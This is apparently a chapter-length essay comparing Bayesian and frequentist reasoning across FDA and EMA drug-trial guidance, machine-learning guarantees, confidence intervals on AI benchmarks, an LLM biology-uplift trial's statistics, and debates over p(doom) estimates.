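*FDA issues guidance on use of Bayesian methods to support drug development* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that on 9 January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which it had agreed with drug companies to publish. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that Bayesian methods would help with the high cost and long timelines of drug development. This practical case doesn't require anyone to agree with Savage or de Finetti.

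The draft, which is not legally binding, covers drugs and biological products such as vaccines. A company proposes the smallest effect that would count as a benefit, and how probable it must be that the drug's effect exceeds it. The draft describes several ways to choose these numbers. One is to keep the type I error rate at its usual level, as Pfizer and BioNTech did. The FDA thinks this may be appropriate if the prior contains little information, or if the company uses Bayesian methods mainly to adapt a trial while it is running.

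If the prior accurately summarises the existing evidence, a company can instead interpret the posterior probability directly as the probability that the drug works. If that is 98%, the FDA can judge whether a 2% probability that the drug doesn't work is low enough for that disease. The company can also weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, considering how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist.

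Gelman and colleagues call the FDA's willingness to give up type I error control for informative priors a major break from the past. They add that the agency still insists on this control when the prior is uninformative, though the draft's wording is weaker than that. A company needs the FDA's agreement before it gives up the usual limit on type I error. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that most successful Bayesian applications so far have kept that limit.

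A company that gives up the limit has to show in other ways that its trial will rarely give a misleading result. It can simulate many trials with different true effects, analyse each with its chosen prior, and count how many of the successful trials involved a drug that really worked. The simulated effects come from a separate "design prior", and the FDA wants companies to try pessimistic ones too. Otherwise, a company could make its trial look reliable by assuming that its drug probably works.

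The draft is stricter about priors that borrow outside data. The company should explain why it needs to borrow, list the studies it used and left out, and show that it did not pick only the favourable ones. It should also report how many patients' data the prior is equivalent to. Data from randomised trials are preferable to records of patients who all received the same treatment, because comparisons within a trial usually rest on fewer and more plausible assumptions.

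Companies often need to give earlier data less than full weight. Otherwise, adult results might be enough for a drug to pass in children, whatever happened in the children's trial. In the 30-patient example, counting the 20 earlier patients in full would make the researchers 99.6% sure, before they treated anyone new, that the rate exceeded 50%.

Researchers can also let the new data determine how much they borrow from the earlier trial. Suppose they give half the prior's weight to the full results from the 20 earlier patients and the other half to a uniform prior. If 24 of the 30 new patients improve, a rate similar to the earlier one, the weight on the earlier results rises to 78%. If only 12 improve, it falls to 6%. This offers some protection when the two trials conflict, but the researchers still have to justify starting at half, and the method may not detect a small conflict.

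The FDA advises against using the type I error rate to measure how much a trial borrows, partly because methods like this mixture borrow less when the new results are close to no effect, so the error rate alone doesn't fully measure the borrowing. Companies should instead repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors and report how the conclusion changes. Gelman and colleagues' advice on priors comes down to stating the prior clearly and showing readers how much it affects the result.

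These requirements address the old complaint that priors are arbitrary without settling what a prior means. The FDA wants the company to declare the prior before the trial, justify it from evidence and test whether the conclusion depends on it. It doesn't ask whether the prior is anyone's true credence or the only one that logic permits. A company can still choose a prior that suits it, but other people can check the choice and object before the results arrive.

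### Comments and the European position

Drug companies welcomed the draft but wanted fewer demands and more certainty. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the trade group PhRMA feared the paperwork would discourage companies from using uninformative priors. BIO, another trade group, asked the FDA to say more clearly when it expects companies to control the type I error rate, as did the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2026). The American Academy of Pediatrics wanted the FDA to recognise that adult data may be relevant to a teenager but much less so to a small child.

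The FDA had apparently not finalized its draft Bayesian guidance by October 2026, when *Discussion on “Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs”* (2026) still cited the draft. China's drug regulator published its own Bayesian guidance soon after the FDA's draft, according to RWE Collaborative (2026).

European regulators have been more cautious. An international guideline of 1998 allowed Bayesian methods if the reasons for using them were clear and the conclusions robust. However, EMA's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) says it is still unclear when regulators can accept these methods in trials meant to confirm that a drug works. It also asks which other error rates might be acceptable when borrowing makes strict type I error control impossible. The agency plans to publish a draft of the reflection paper in September 2027 and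 the final version in June 2028.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and companies agree on common standards, has drafted a guideline that includes Bayesian methods. *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) covers trials that can change while they are running. Speakers at the EMA workshop said the draft stresses type I error control and may require extra justification for Bayesian designs.

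In *Perspectives on Bayesian statistics in regulatory decision making*, the Dutch statistician Peter van de Ven asked how regulators could keep the "severity of testing" consistent between frequentist and Bayesian approaches. The worry is reasonable because a company that can choose between a conventional trial and one that borrows favourable data will be tempted to choose whichever is easier to pass.

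Regulators can also disagree about the same evidence. Participants at the EMA workshop discussed a Bayesian result that the FDA had accepted and the EMA had not, which suggested that the FDA trusted the prior information more than the EMA did. Sensitivity analyses can show that a drug's approval depends on an earlier trial, but the agencies still have to judge whether that trial is relevant enough to include as evidence.

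## The two traditions in machine learning and AI testing

A machine learning program finds a rule in data. For example, it may learn to recognise spam from emails that people have already sorted. A rule that fits the old emails may fail on new ones, so developers need to know how far to trust it. Frequentists try to limit how often the program will choose a bad rule, while Bayesians assign probabilities to the possible rules.

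### Guarantees without a prior

The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out the basis of the frequentist approach around 1970. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant developed a related theory, now called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

Suppose a spam rule can require each of 20 keywords to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. That allows 3²⁰ rules, or about 3.5 billion. If a rule is wrong about more than 5% of emails, it has at most a 0.95ⁿ chance of sorting *n* random emails without a mistake. The chance that at least one rule this bad does so is at most 3²⁰ × 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* is 487. So a program that always picks a rule that fits 487 random emails perfectly will pick one with an error rate above 5% in at most 5% of repeated samples.

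This argument gives no rule a prior probability. It does assume that the old and new emails come from the same source, so it fails if spammers change their tactics.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis extended the argument to infinite families of rules by counting the different ways a family can label a set of points. Straight lines can split three points in every possible way, unless the points are in a row, but they can't do this for any set of four. Large neural networks are far more flexible. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks to fit completely random labels, so a guarantee that covers everything such a network could learn is too weak to be useful.

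Developers therefore usually test on held-out data, which played no part in training. If they fix one spam rule in advance, 59 fresh emails without a mistake are enough for the same 5% guarantee. The first calculation required 428 more because the rule was chosen from billions. Frequentists similarly demand stronger evidence from someone who has run twenty tests.

Developers can weaken a held-out test by using it repeatedly to choose between models. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the first and 11 to 14 on the second. But the models kept nearly the same ranking, and the researchers attributed the fall mainly to slightly harder images rather than to repeated use of the original tests. Even a careful attempt to repeat a test may therefore sample from a different population.

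### Bayesian neural networks

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Developers often discourage large weights by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares. We can derive this penalty from a prior.

Suppose a model predicts each result y as w·x, the sum of its inputs multiplied by their weights. Suppose also that the errors are normally distributed with variance σ², and that each weight has a normal prior centred on zero with variance τ². The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, so its negative logarithm is, apart from a constant,

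Σ(y − w·x)²/(2σ²) + Σw²/(2τ²).

The most probable weights make this as small as possible. Multiplying by 2σ² doesn't change which weights do so, and gives

Σ(y − w·x)² + λΣw², where λ = σ²/τ².

This is the squared error plus the penalty. For example, if there is one weight, x is always 1, and three results average 4, the unpenalised estimate is 4. With λ = 1, it is 12/(3 + 1), or 3. A developer who believes that weights are usually small should use a large λ. But most developers choose λ by trying several values on held-out data, and they need not believe the corresponding prior. They also keep only the peak of the posterior, which doesn't show how uncertain the weights are.

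In the early 1990s the physicist David MacKay used the rest of the posterior too. He approximated the posterior by a bell curve around its peak and showed how to choose λ from the training data alone. Radford Neal, a computer scientist in Toronto, instead sampled networks from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo and averaged their predictions.

Neal also proved in the 1990s that, under suitable priors, a network with one extremely wide layer behaves like a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions in which the function's values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. Suppose we expect temperatures in two nearby towns to average 15°C, with a standard deviation of 5°C and a correlation of 0.8. If we measure 20°C in the first town, our estimate for the second rises to 19°C and its standard deviation falls to 3°C. For a distant town with a correlation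 of 0.1, the estimate rises only to 15.5°C, and we remain almost as uncertain as before. Gaussian processes can therefore show when a prediction is far from any data, although exact calculations become very slow with large datasets.

### Cold posteriors

In Bayesian theory, a network should average its predictions over the posterior distribution of its weights, but this worked badly in some large networks. In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues tested Bayesian networks that classified images and film reviews. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature. Bayes' theorem requires T = 1, but the networks predicted best at much lower temperatures. At T = 1 they did worse than networks trained in the ordinary way, which have a single set of weights.

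Lowering the temperature amounts to counting the evidence more than once. In the drug trial with a uniform prior, setting T to ½ would treat nine improvements in twelve patients as eighteen in twenty-four. The probability that the improvement rate exceeds one half would rise from 0.954 to 0.993 without any new data.

In 2021 Laurence Aitchison suggested that the way image datasets are built justifies some of this extra confidence. Dataset builders often keep only pictures that several people label the same way. If three people independently chose the same label, it provides as much evidence as three separate labels, so T = ⅓ would be correct for a model that assumed one labeller. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues, who ran a much more accurate sampler on 512 processors, found little need for cold posteriors and attributed the effect mainly to data augmentation, the practice of training on flipped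 and cropped copies of images. But in 2022 Seth Nabarro and colleagues found that the effect persisted even when they used a likelihood that properly accounted for these copies. Vincent Fortuin and colleagues found that better priors reduced the effect in simple networks but slightly increased it in one more complex type.

In these explanations, the problem comes from the model or the prior rather than from Bayes' theorem. That is reasonable, since the theorem doesn't guarantee good predictions from bad assumptions. But researchers discovered the problem by testing the networks on held-out data, and someone who judged the networks only by their coherence would have had no reason to look for it.

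### Guarantees that survive a bad prior

PAC-Bayes theory combines a prior with a frequentist guarantee. Developers choose a distribution P over rules before they see the data. Afterwards they choose another distribution, Q, and draw a rule from it to make each prediction. A common version of the bound, which builds on work by David McAllester in the late 1990s, holds for every Q at once with probability at least 1 − δ over samples of *n* independent examples:

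error on new data ≤ error on the examples + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

Both errors are averages over Q. KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. If Q puts all its probability on a single rule that had probability *p* under P, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/*p*). With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound adds 2.8 percentage points to the observed error if *p* was one in a thousand, 3.8 if it was one in a billion, and 34 if it was 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

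People call P a "prior", but it need not be anyone's credence, and Q need not follow from it by Bayes' theorem. P only has to be fixed independently of the data. The bound remains valid even if P is absurd, though it may then be too loose to use. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to bound the error of a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. Their bound of about 16% was a great improvement on earlier bounds, but it was still less informative than the test, where the error was about 3%.

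Conformal prediction gives intervals with guaranteed coverage. Suppose a model forecasts delivery times, and its errors on nine deliveries that it was not trained on were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 15 minutes. If the next delivery is exchangeable with these nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten errors, so there is an 80% chance that it is at most 10 minutes, the eighth smallest of the nine. If the model forecasts 30 minutes, the 80% interval is 20 to 40 minutes. In general, for *n* past errors and coverage 1 − α, we use the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Nine errors are too few for a 95% interval, because the formula gives a rank of ten.

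The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, because a bad model just produces wide intervals. Like Neyman's guarantee, it holds on average, in this case over repeated samples and new deliveries. If nine in ten deliveries are in the city, the intervals could contain 85% of city times and only 35% of rural ones and still achieve 80% overall. A rural customer would again have a reference class problem, in this case whether to use the overall 80% or the rural 35%.

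*The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) describes how to combine conformal prediction with a Bayesian model. The model calculates how well each possible delivery time fits the earlier ones, and the conformal rule determines which times to include. A good prior can narrow the interval, but the coverage doesn't depend on having one. By contrast, Haußmann and colleagues note that Bayesian neural networks that use approximate calculations depend more on empirical checks.

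### Do language models learn as Bayesians?

A language model can often perform a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that it is a form of Bayesian inference, in which training supplies a prior over possible tasks and the examples update that prior.

Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested this in 2024 with a requirement related to de Finetti's exchangeability. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the first of two coin tosses. For the second toss, it gives heads 0.8 if the first was heads and 0.5 if it was tails. Before either toss, its overall probability of heads on the second is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.68. But a Bayesian who thinks the order of tosses doesn't matter must give heads the same probability on both. Falck and his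 colleagues found violations of this kind in several language models and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

More recent findings are mixed. In 2025 Ritwik Gupta and colleagues gave language models sequences of biased coin tosses and found that the models updated roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, but often started from poor priors. Leon Chlon and colleagues argued in the same year that models violate exchangeability because they encode each example's position, but that their predictions can still be nearly optimal when averaged over different orderings of the examples. In December 2025 Vishal Misra and two colleagues reported that small networks trained on artificial tasks matched the exact posterior almost perfectly.

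Tal Linzen and colleagues found in 2025 that language models recommending flights to simulated travellers learned little about the travellers' preferences after the first round. The models improved when the researchers trained them to imitate a Bayesian program.

A network can learn to make Bayesian predictions, but ordinary training on text doesn't guarantee that it will. Approximate agreement with Bayesian predictions is weak evidence that a model actually uses a Bayesian process, because researchers can often find some prior that fits its answers. A clear violation of exchangeability is better evidence that the model isn't strictly Bayesian, but a small violation may hardly affect its accuracy.

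### Error bars on benchmarks

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats these questions as a random sample from an infinite, unseen population, much like Fisher's imaginary patients. By the central limit theorem, the average of a large sample approximately follows a bell curve. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 77.5% to 82.5%.

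Whether we need that population depends on what we want to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark itself from accuracy on all similar questions. The second measure requires someone to decide which questions count as similar. One model may be significantly better than another on the first measure but not on the second, because the choice of benchmark questions adds uncertainty to the second.

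Related questions also contain less information than independent ones. In a reading test with several questions on each passage, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied mathematics problems generated from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score varied between samples with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, this rose to 9.2, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu restored coverage to at least 93% by using results on other questions to estimate how much templates differ. A Bayesian could put the same information in a prior, but both Bayesian and frequentist intervals will be too narrow if the analyst treats the problems as independent.

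The central limit formula can also fail on small benchmarks. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. A frequentist alternative, the Wilson interval, runs from 83.9% to 100%, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior runs from 83.9% to 99.9%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared frequentist and Bayesian intervals for a model's accuracy on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well for a single model. When questions were related, only a Bayesian method that accounted for this had the right coverage at every benchmark size.

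The comparison favours the Bayesian methods, though, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform prior that the Bayesian intervals used. A correctly calculated 95% credible interval must then contain the true accuracy 95% of the time on average. When they tried other distributions of true accuracies, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as those from the central limit theorem, which is better evidence for using the Bayesian methods.

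Frequentist methods have since done better in one of these comparisons. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests with fewer than 100 items. When two models answered the same right-or-wrong questions, a frequentist interval had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer's Bayesian one and was much faster to calculate. For comparing ratings on a five-point scale, Arawjo recommends a Bayesian interval, which he calls a "confidence interval" for simplicity. He chooses between frequentist and Bayesian methods entirely by their performance in simulations.

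Others prefer Bayesian methods for the kinds of conclusions they allow. *LearnLM* (2024), which evaluates a version of Google's Gemini for teaching, uses them because they assign probabilities directly to hypotheses. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends collecting more answers until a credible interval is narrow enough. This stopping rule is less worrying than stopping when one model pulls ahead, because it depends on precision rather than on a favourable result.

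Most of these methods use priors that contain little information. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that testers who use such priors ignore what they already know, and proposes representing vague prior knowledge as ranges of probabilities. But Bowyer and colleagues warn that strong priors can introduce bias. A developer that used a favourable prior for its own model would raise the same suspicion as a drug company that used a favourable prior for its own drug.

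### Can a chatbot help a novice make a virus?

The choice of analysis matters more when a test measures how dangerous a model is. Language models do well on written biology tests, so many people worry that they could help novices make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory with harmless materials in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

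For eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The main question, registered in advance, was how many would complete the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

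Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62, one-sided p = 0.759). The trial therefore gives no evidence that the models helped novices complete the whole sequence.

The trial is also poor evidence that the models didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the trial produced far fewer successes. At the actual success rate without models, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By Mayo's standard, it was therefore not a severe test of the claim that models have no large effect.

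After seeing these results, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. It allowed for differences in people's skill and let each task's results inform the estimates for the others, much as Efron and Morris combined the baseball players' averages. The model estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical new task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. It gave an 85.5% probability of any improvement.

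The two analyses seem to disagree mainly because they use different data. The Bayesian analysis combines five tasks, including some that the main comparison leaves out, such as growing cells, where 69% of people with language models succeeded and 55% of those without did. A frequentist could also combine the five tasks. A Bayesian who looked only at the central tasks, which nine people completed, and used uniform priors for both success rates would give a probability of about 37% that the models helped.

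People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people have to complete the early steps of a task to reach the later ones.

The Bayesian result supports the modest claim that language models probably gave novices some help with individual tasks. A 14.5% chance of no improvement is substantial, and the figure depends on treating the tasks as similar enough to combine. Hong and colleagues say the interval likely rules out an effect above 2.62 times. This limit applies to a typical task, novices like those in the study, and the models of mid-2025, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

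The researchers also changed their main test, because so few people had succeeded that the original would have been unreliable. They did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new test to favour either. They chose the Bayesian model afterwards, so its 85.5% result is a good reason to run a larger trial with that analysis registered in advance.

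## The arguments over credences in AI catastrophe

Researchers can measure how much a language model helps novices in a laboratory, but they can't run a trial to find out whether AI will destroy humanity, so people in the field state credences, which they call their p(doom). According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some use the term for literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization, and there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill everyone.

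Critics of p(doom) make three different claims. Some hold that an event like AI catastrophe has no probability. Others accept that a person can have a credence in it, but think the number is evidence only of that person's state of mind. Others say only that governments should not impose costly policies because of such numbers. Refuting one of these claims often does not refute the other two.

### Predicting what nobody has discovered

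Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast Increments, deny that probability applies to AI catastrophe. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, Masrani borrows Karl Popper's argument that we can't predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and we can't predict what we will know in future without already knowing it. Masrani thinks this also rules out probabilities, since we would have to spread them over events we can't yet describe. He calls the argument a disproof of statements such as "Existential catastrophe via unaligned artificial intelligence: 10%". He makes an exception for conditional predictions, which have the form "if X happens, Y will happen".

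Chugg and Masrani's position differs from von Mises's frequentism, and they say in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of their podcast, that they are not defending frequentism. In the debate *Is P(doom) Meaningful?* (2024), hosted by Liron Shapira, Chugg accepted numerical probabilities for asteroid strikes because astronomers have counted asteroids and understand how they move. He thought probability was not a useful tool for nuclear war.

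Popper's argument shows that nobody can describe a discovery before making it, but people can still judge how likely a discovery is. Someone who has no idea how to make a better malaria vaccine can have a sensible opinion about whether researchers will find one by 2035. If the argument ruled out forecasts of everything that depends on future knowledge, it would rule out forecasts of elections and wars, which depend partly on what people learn in the meantime. Yet Tetlock's volunteers forecast those well. A Popperian can reply that short-range forecasts work because little new knowledge arrives in a few months, but that shows only that long-range forecasts are harder, which both sides accept.

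Masrani also has opinions that look very much like credences. He refused to give Shapira a p(doom), but he put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. He called humanity's next hundred years "solid", and agreed that he would not have said so at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. He would say how strongly he believed something, but not in numbers, because numbers lead people to compare things they shouldn't. That is close to Keynes's view that we can rank some probabilities without measuring them. Someone who ranks AI catastrophe with the Rapture has judged it very improbable, and we can ask for his evidence just as we would if he had said 10%.

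### What a credence is evidence of

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends probabilities for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). In his example, Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, gives a 17% probability that an American president will be impeached. Alexander argues that 17% is a better number than 38% because the team is well calibrated, other good forecasters reach similar figures, and an oil trader who relied on the team would do better than one who picked numbers at random. If someone insists that 17% is not really a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. His own figure for AI destroying all humans before 2100 is 20%.

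This argument is a good answer to people who say that no such probability exists, but it gives little support to the 20%. The 17% is useful because the team has made many similar forecasts that turned out well, whereas nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about landing on Mars, but thinks a number is still the clearest way to state a lightly held opinion.

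Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* accepts that credences exist but denies that p(doom) tells us about the world. Its main complaint is that there is no record to check p(doom) against. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to estimate that 36 in 100 children died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown his mistake. If someone's p(doom) is 30%, neither survival nor extinction would show that it was wrong. The same is true of one day's weather forecast, but forecasters have long records that can be checked.

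Alexander also compares citing the p(doom) of Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, to citing climatologists' belief in global warming. In both cases, we are citing experts whose reasons we could read. The comparison is weak because climatologists largely agree and AI researchers do not. The Cosmos essay describes a hypothetical group of cardiologists who study the same scans but put the risk of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%, so we would not learn much from any one of them.

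Even plentiful data may not help estimate the probability of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers over 13,000 terrorist attacks recorded across 50 years. The number of deaths per attack follows a regular pattern, and extending it to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the deadliest attacks the pattern covers killed only about a thousand times as many people as the smallest, and extinction would kill about ten million times more than that. If the line plotting the pattern bent very slightly downwards, the estimate could be 1,000 times lower.

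Titotal also warns against treating ignorance as a reason to assign a high probability. He imagines a man called Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption within 50 years, so he puts the chance at 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. Ed's mistake shows that uncertainty alone can't justify such a minimum. The essay also argues that nothing in principle prevents people from building superintelligence, and its case for the 1% minimum depends on reasons of that kind.

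Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' opinions may be the best evidence available but objects to reducing them to a single probability. Suppose we have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. One side in six certainly has a star, a figure Lohn calls Belief, and four in six could have one, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The gap between the two is due to ignorance. If we assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is one in three.

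Lohn applies this to an expert whose p(doom) is 25%. She might have strong evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and three quarters against. Or she might assign 0.1% to evidence for catastrophe, 0.3% to evidence against it and 99.6% to ignorance. Both cases give 25% because the ratio is 1 to 3, but Plausibility is 25% in the first and 99.7% in the second. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is on each side. Alexander would not object, since he also thinks we should ask how much someone knows, but he doesn't expect to learn that from the probability itself. However, a range from 0.1% to 99.7% would not help a government choose a policy, just as the planner could not decide from the range of flood risks whether to build the barrier.

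### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower claim in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay for their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They say they largely agree with Alexander and do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events. They object to governments relying on forecasts of AI catastrophe, but not to the forecasts as academic work or as a guide to private decisions. They think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none works in this case.

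One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts, which is accurate enough for its purposes. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that no reference class is perfect and that the two cases differ in degree. A reader of AI as Normal Technology suggested counting encounters between peoples with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. Counting those would give a very high risk once AI is both more capable than people and separate from them, while counting past technologies would give a very low one, so the choice of class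 matters far more here than it did for Mr X's life insurance.

Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help scientists estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation a human-level AI would need by assuming it needs as much as a brain uses, but that doesn't show whether people could control such an AI.

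The last way to justify an estimate is to ask people to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even after months of argument in a tournament, some participants' estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more, and their written reasons were mostly speculation. A good record on other questions doesn't help much. We would not believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year, even if she had predicted many elections correctly.

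Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the numbers are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting. And they doubt that policymakers understand the numbers. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vaguely as the original fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

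### How many forecasts would expose an exaggeration

Narayanan and Kapoor's most technical argument is that no one can tell from a forecaster's record whether she exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different questions and know the true probabilities, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster must make on the order of 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score. They conclude that this sort of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

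We can redo the calculation. Let *d* be F's average advantage per question, and *s* the standard deviation of the difference between one score of F's and one of G's. The number of questions needed is roughly

n = (1.645 × s/d)²,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives 95% confidence in one direction. F and G differ only on the 1% of events with probabilities below 1%, so under the logarithmic score *d* is just 0.000025. When they answer different questions, luck makes *s* about 0.71, and *n* is about 2 billion. That is even more than Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate, which leaves out constant factors.

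But forecasters in a tournament usually answer the same questions. F and G then get identical scores on the 99% of questions where their forecasts are identical, so most of the luck cancels out. *s* falls to 0.005, and *n* falls to roughly 100,000.

| What F and G forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
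| The same questions | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Counting gives a similar result. Among 100,000 questions, about 1,000 concern events with a true probability below 1%. These probabilities average 0.5%, so about five of the events will happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. If we ask only about rare events, we need only those 1,000 questions.

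Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. If she made this forecast for 300 such independent events, probably none would happen. If each event really had a 1% probability, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened.

So exaggeration of small risks can sometimes be detected. It is still hard to detect in practice, since the Good Judgment Project asked only about 500 questions in four years, and few can have concerned events as rare as this. More importantly, someone could pass a test on 1,000 rare events and still be badly wrong about AI, because the test covers other subjects. Waiting won't help much either. If humanity survives the century, that will favour a forecaster who put the risk at one in a million over one who put it at 1% by a ratio of only 1.01 to 1. The corrected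 calculation removes one of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to track records but leaves the reference class problem as serious as before.

They add that the logarithmic score encourages forecasters to report the high end of their range, because it penalizes underestimates of rare events heavily. They say more accurately in a footnote that an uncertain forecaster should report her average. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100. The average is 0.34%, far above the middle value of 0.01%. Reporting it isn't an exaggeration, because it is her overall probability of the event.

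### What a decision implies

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people make claims about likelihood whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote of policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that readers will interpret differently. Hickman also thought changes in a forecast are informative. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. It rose to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion, while some news outlets were still publishing articles that said Russia wouldn't invade.

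Hickman describes a man whose p(doom) is one in a million. He gives a 1% probability to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and he would raise his p(doom) to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are incoherent. They imply that the chance of the attack followed by doom is 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, so his p(doom) must be at least ten times what he says. The example unintentionally supports the case for using numbers, because nobody could have found the mistake if he had only called doom "extremely unlikely". Correcting the mistake would make his opinions consistent, but they could still be inaccurate.

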